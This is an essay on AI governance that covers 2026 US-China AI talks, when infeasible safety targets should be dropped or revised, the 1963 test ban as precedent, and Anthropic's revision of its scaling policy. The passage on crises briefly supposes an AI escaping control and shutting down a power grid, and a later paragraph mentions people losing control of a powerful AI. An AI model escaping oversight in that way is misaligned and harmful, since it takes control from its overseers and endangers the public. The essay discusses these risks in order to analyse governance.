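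The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the US and Chinese governments to alert each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods is a much weaker step than requiring tests, but it would give officials on both sides practice working together on a technical problem.

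Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described a shared principle but no system of inspection. Outsiders would also find it extremely hard to check whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's. On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

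The US and China kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* saw few concrete results from the year's three summits, and one thought China's aim was just to "keep talking". The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

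Neither government has offered to limit training, so this record supports the pessimists on that question. It gives less support to the claim that cooperation is at a standstill. Within three months, two governments that distrust each other set up a dialogue and agreed to warn each other of accidents, which fits the idea that rivals want to avoid surprises. It is still unknown whether they would use the channel to report an embarrassing incident.

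### Would a crisis make more possible?

Chatham House thinks that lasting international rules for AI may appear only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, for example, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Events in 2026 followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The attack on Hugging Face in July came before the executives' calls for a slowdown, new proposals for oversight from senators of both parties, and the incident channel with China. The attack was not the only cause, since an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning also drew attention to the issue in September.

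Other evidence makes agreement on limits look less likely. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States, which was leaving the World Health Organization, took no part. Trump dismissed the dangers of AI after the Hugging Face attack, when he had more evidence of them than before. Investors could also lose money from a slowdown. On the first trading day after the calls for one, shares in Nvidia fell by 3 per cent, AMD by 4 per cent, Intel by 6 per cent, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, by 11 per cent. One day's prices are weak evidence, but investors with holdings this large can put a lot of pressure on a government.

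Much would depend on the kind of crisis. An accident in which an AI escaped and did serious damage in both countries would make the shared danger harder to deny and move both governments towards the assurance game. A war in which AI gave one side a quick victory would do the opposite by showing how much a cheat could gain. Some events could be read either way. If an escaped American agent shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing might see an accident or an attack. Chatham House warns that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence. The incident channel could matter a great deal in the first few hours.

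A crisis also changes what people want much faster than it changes what they can do. Inspectors could reach known data centres fairly soon after a disaster, but secure meters inside the chips would still be years away. Any limit that companies and states agreed on in the first few weeks would have to rely on the equipment and staff they already had.

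## When should a governance target be dropped or revised?

Some AI governance targets will still be out of reach when they fall due. Whoever set such a target can drop it, lower it, postpone it, or keep it and develop the means to meet it. The best response depends largely on why the target is out of reach.

| Obstacle | Response it usually supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Drop the target, or replace it with one that avoids the constraint | A test that correctly labels every possible program safe or unsafe |
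| Unready technology | Postpone, with a date and money for research | Secure meters inside AI chips |
| Weak institution | Keep the target and phase it in as staff arrive | Resident examiners at frontier developers |
| Unwilling actor | Keep the target if that actor bears the duty; otherwise lower it or make it conditional | A pause that rivals would have to join |

The clearest case for dropping or revising a target is when a hard constraint makes it impossible to meet. For instance, a law requiring the recall of published model weights should be replaced by one requiring approval before publication.

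Postponing a target because the technology isn't ready makes sense only if the target will still matter at the later date. Secure chip meters, for example, may not be in wide use before mid-2032, and by then more efficient training might have made dangerous runs too small to detect. A cruder limit that inspectors can check now by counting chips might achieve more than a precise one introduced too late.

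Weak institutions are usually easier to fix, since governments can hire and train people. But a delay, such as the EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk systems, helps only if someone uses the extra time.

It is harder to decide whether to drop or revise a target when the obstacle is unwillingness. Relaxing a duty that a company could perform rewards the company for refusing. But if a target depends on rivals who refuse to cooperate, a promise to stop if the others do may be the most that one party can usefully offer.

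### What it costs to keep a target or drop it

Koonin argues that trying to control AI comprehensively will waste resources, burden the actors who comply and create an illusion of safety. The illusion may be the most dangerous of these effects, because people who believe a limit works have less reason to prepare for its failure. Developers can ignore an unenforceable rule without penalty, so the burden falls only on those who comply. Officials who spend years negotiating a treaty that nobody will keep have less time for other work, such as protecting power grids from AI-enabled attacks.

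An unreachable target can also distort the evidence about risk. If a company must stop work once its model crosses a threshold, its staff have an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

Dropping a target too soon removes pressure on the people who could have met it. It also weakens the case for paying for research, inspectors or equipment, so a target can become infeasible because people judged it to be. These losses are easy to overlook because, unlike a failed inspection scheme, an inspection method that researchers would have invented if the target had been kept leaves no public record.

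### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can pursue an ambitious target worth 100 units or a modest one worth 20. The ambitious target has a 10% chance of success, and the government would lose 10 units if it failed. The modest target has a 70% chance of success, and the government would lose nothing if it failed.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
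| Ambitious target, nothing left after failure | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 | 1 |
| Modest target | 0.7 × 20 | 14 |
| Ambitious target, half of failures still yield the modest result | 0.1 × 100 + 0.45 × 20 − 0.45 × 10 | 14.5 |

The modest target looks far better than the ambitious one unless many failed attempts at the ambitious target still achieve the modest result. In the last row, half of the failures do so without any loss, which narrowly reverses the ranking. The ambitious target comes out ahead only if at least 48 per cent of failures yield the modest result. If every failure brought a loss of 10, including those that yielded the modest result, the ambitious target's value would be only 10.

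A failed attempt to reach a governance target is more likely to produce something useful if its parts can be adopted separately. Negotiators who fail to agree on a training limit might still agree on a chip register or a channel for reporting incidents, whereas if they pursue an all-or-nothing treaty, they might get neither.

Building better means can also change the ranking. If research costing 5 units raised the ambitious target's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, its value would be 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 18, even if a failed attempt produced nothing useful. A government might still prefer the modest target if it couldn't bear the loss, because expected values don't reflect how badly a failure would hurt it.

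### The theory of the second best

The comparison assumes that the modest result is worth having. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that a partial step towards an ideal can make things worse. If the ideal requires several conditions and one is unattainable, meeting more of the others may do harm, and the best available arrangement may look quite different from the ideal.

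A factory that pollutes a river and has no competitors is a simple example. Ideally, the government would tax the pollution and open the market to competition. A monopolist usually produces less than competing firms would, to keep its price high. If the government can't tax the pollution, opening the market will increase output and therefore pollution, and people who live by the river may end up worse off.

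Risk can also rise when only some AI developers hold back. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous model. The chance of a disaster is 2 per cent if the careful one is first and 10 per cent if the careless one is, so it is 6 per cent if both race. If both wait for better safeguards, it falls to 1 per cent. But if only the careful developer waits, the careless one will be first, and the chance rises to 10 per cent, which is higher than if neither had waited.

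This result depends on the careful developer's pause having no effect on its rival. If the pause had a chance r of persuading the rival to wait too, the risk would be 10 − 9r per cent, which is below 6 per cent when r is more than about 44 per cent. People who agree about the danger of a race may therefore disagree about whether one company should pause, only because they have different expectations of how others would respond.

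Koonin applies the argument to countries. He thinks rules that slow Western developers without equally slowing others amount to "strategic abdication", and he wants the United States to treat leadership in AI as a goal in itself. His argument is strongest against limits on the speed of development and much weaker against incident reports or outside audits, which need not reduce a country's lead by much.

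### The nuclear test ban of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. As War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments that measure ground movement could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site, but they could also use the visit to spy.

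Each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty it would accept, not a scientist's calculation. A compromise of five might still not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required on-site inspections. They had narrowed the target to what each side could check without entering the other's territory.

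The 1963 partial nuclear test ban worked well at reducing radioactive fallout from the countries that joined, but it did much less to limit weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out most of its nuclear tests after that year. The treaty may also have weakened public pressure for a complete ban, since fallout had been a major cause of concern.

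The treaty's preamble promised further negotiations towards ending all tests but set no date. A comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force. As instruments for detecting explosions improved enormously, the obstacle, which had been partly technical, became mainly political.

A limit on AI training could follow the same course. Governments might agree to restrict the largest training runs, which they can detect, and exempt post-training, smaller runs and the extra compute that models use to reason. The agreement could still be worthwhile, but developers would shift their efforts to the exempt activities. The drafters would need to estimate how dangerous those activities could be and set a date for reconsidering the exemptions.

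### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause if it could not introduce them in time. Anthropic defined the nearer levels in detail and left the more distant ones largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what they would require.

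Anthropic's pledge to pause had an escape clause, though many people took the pledge as unconditional. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

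Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) credits the earlier policy with leading the company to build increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and to activate the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same ideas.

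The company gives three reasons why the rest of the plan failed. First, its danger thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

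The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments came to care more about competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

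Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

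Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing protections, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It turned the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the industry.

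The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

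None of the three obstacles is a hard constraint. Evaluation science and computer security are not ready yet, and reluctant governments can change their minds. These are better reasons to postpone the target, or make it conditional on others, than to drop it. Anthropic did some of this by keeping the stronger safeguards as recommendations and funding ambitious security research. But it set no date for reconsidering the pledge, and its two conditions for delay concern competitors, not politics. By September 2026, the heads of the largest developers were calling for a slower pace, so one of the reasons given in February had already weakened.

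### What the critics replied

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change early if it wasn't going to keep its promise. He still considers the change a breach of a promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make companies and governments less willing to trust one another. In his view, the old escape clause was for emergencies, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross a danger threshold.

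Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had written that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He later said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would never move. Even on that reading, the pledge had reassured some outsiders more than its wording justified.

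Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but came to favour it on balance. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. Under the second option, Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They think the third was best, although they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks. They also point out that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would alarm people far less than a pause.

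They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. If a company calls a target infeasible because of its competitors, a good test of its sincerity is whether it welcomes a law that binds them all. Anthropic's later calls for compulsory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself fit that standard better than its February position did.

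In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week postponement in November probably doesn't meet that condition, but it shows that the company will sometimes delay training when no pledge requires it.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change was a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI's capabilities (relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). If he is right, the same gap will threaten other targets that depend on measuring danger precisely.

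### From prevention to resilience

Koonin would give up trying to stop capable AI from being built and prepare to live with it. He recommends protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, learning to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and securing model weights and supply chains. He compares this to civil defence, which is meant to limit the damage from an attack, and calls it less ambitious but more achievable.

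Much of this would be useful with or without treaties, and a country can start without its rivals' consent. But resilience can also be hard to achieve. Koonin doesn't estimate how much protection a given budget would buy, and defenders may need years to repair old systems that an AI can attack in hours. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but few preparations would help much if people permanently lost control of a very powerful AI.

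Koonin thinks today's limits may not last. He wants public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave. Companies underinvest in it because everyone shares the benefits. Success would make oversight easier, so even his realist programme includes developing the means to meet targets he now considers out of reach.

### Low-regret preparation

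Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing frontier AI would do more good than harm. They still want the United States to prepare, because their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible without preparation. Under that plan, governments would define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

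To limit the cost of being wrong, they set five conditions for any measure:

- It targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It is cheap, or clearly useful, even if the feared risks never appear.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries.
- It avoids creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

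Their recommendations include research on verification, more technical capacity in government and preparation for international talks. They also want Congress to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

This approach suits uncertainty about feasibility because it keeps a target without depending entirely on it. In the worked comparison, the spending raises the ambitious target's chance of success. But "low-regret" measures can conflict. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, which could make an agreement with China harder to reach. And 23 measures that are each cheap may together need more skilled officials than the government has.

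Preparation can also replace a decision. A government could fund verification research for ten years without saying what result would lead it to adopt a limit.

### Triggers and review dates

If-then commitments are meant to prevent that kind of drift by settling the response in advance. Anthropic's experience suggests they work best when outsiders can tell when the trigger has been met and whoever made the commitment can carry out the response. OpenAI's proposal to pause training automatically when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time meets both conditions. A commitment to protect a model from the best state hackers if it could help build a biological weapon meets neither, because experts may disagree about whether the model has that ability and the company can't yet provide that protection.

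Even a clear commitment gives little assurance if its author can easily rewrite it. Anthropic's (2026) policy log lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April and May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Frequent changes can improve a policy, but they make it harder for outsiders to know which promises will last.

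In its policy, Anthropic commits to "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to meet them. The principle is sound, because a missed goal shows that the effort fell short but doesn't necessarily show that the goal was impossible. But "strive" leaves the company a lot of room to lower its goals anyway, and a law could be stricter.

A review clause could set the review date, the evidence required and the consequences of each outcome before anyone knows the result. Suppose a law schedules a training limit for 2030 that relies on secure chip meters. The clause might require an independent laboratory to spend six months trying to defeat the meters and to report by January 2029. If the laboratory can't defeat them, the planned limit takes effect. If it can, a cruder limit based on chip counts and site visits takes effect, and the laboratory tests the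 meters again two years later.

The clause also needs a default in case the report never arrives. If the limit lapsed, its opponents would gain by obstructing the review. They would have a reason to let the review finish if the cruder limit took effect automatically instead.

The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act contained a clause of this kind. They required carmakers to cut two pollutants by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, but a company could apply for one extra year if it showed that it had tried in good faith and that the technology wasn't available. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency refused the first applications in 1972. After a court told him to reconsider, he granted the extra year but set interim limits, so the companies gained time but were still under pressure to develop the technology. Most new American cars in 1975 had catalytic converters, which remove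 much of the pollution from exhaust gases.

### Who should decide

A company usually knows more than anyone else about what it can achieve, but it also benefits if others accept that a burdensome target is infeasible. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Williams and Freund describe the company as in effect "grading its own homework". In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That may improve the evidence, but under version 3.0 of the policy, the trust is only consulted about policy changes.

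Companies, regulators, researchers and campaigners can all have a stake in whether a target is judged achievable. A regulator that fears blame for a failed rule may welcome a finding that the rule was impossible. Researchers who work on verification may attract more funding if success seems close. Campaigners may resist any revision because they have spent years on the original target. An assessment by a single group therefore deserves suspicion, whether or not it finds the target achievable.

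Technical reviewers with access to the company's records and no financial stake in the answer are best placed to judge whether a target is achievable. Whether the target is worth its drawbacks is a separate question. It involves a choice about who should bear which risks, so in a public law, elected representatives should decide. If reviewers find that a safeguard would delay a product by a year, the representatives still have to decide whether the public should accept the delay.

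A party that asks for relief from a target should have to show what it tried, what it spent, which obstacle remains and what would remove it. Its competitors' achievements are a useful check on that evidence. Anthropic already promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if the cost is comparable. A regulator could go further and refuse to call a safeguard infeasible once any developer has implemented it at a reasonable cost.

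Rival states have no regulator above them to rule on such claims. A treaty between them would have to name its reviewers at the start, before either side knew which state would want the target relaxed.
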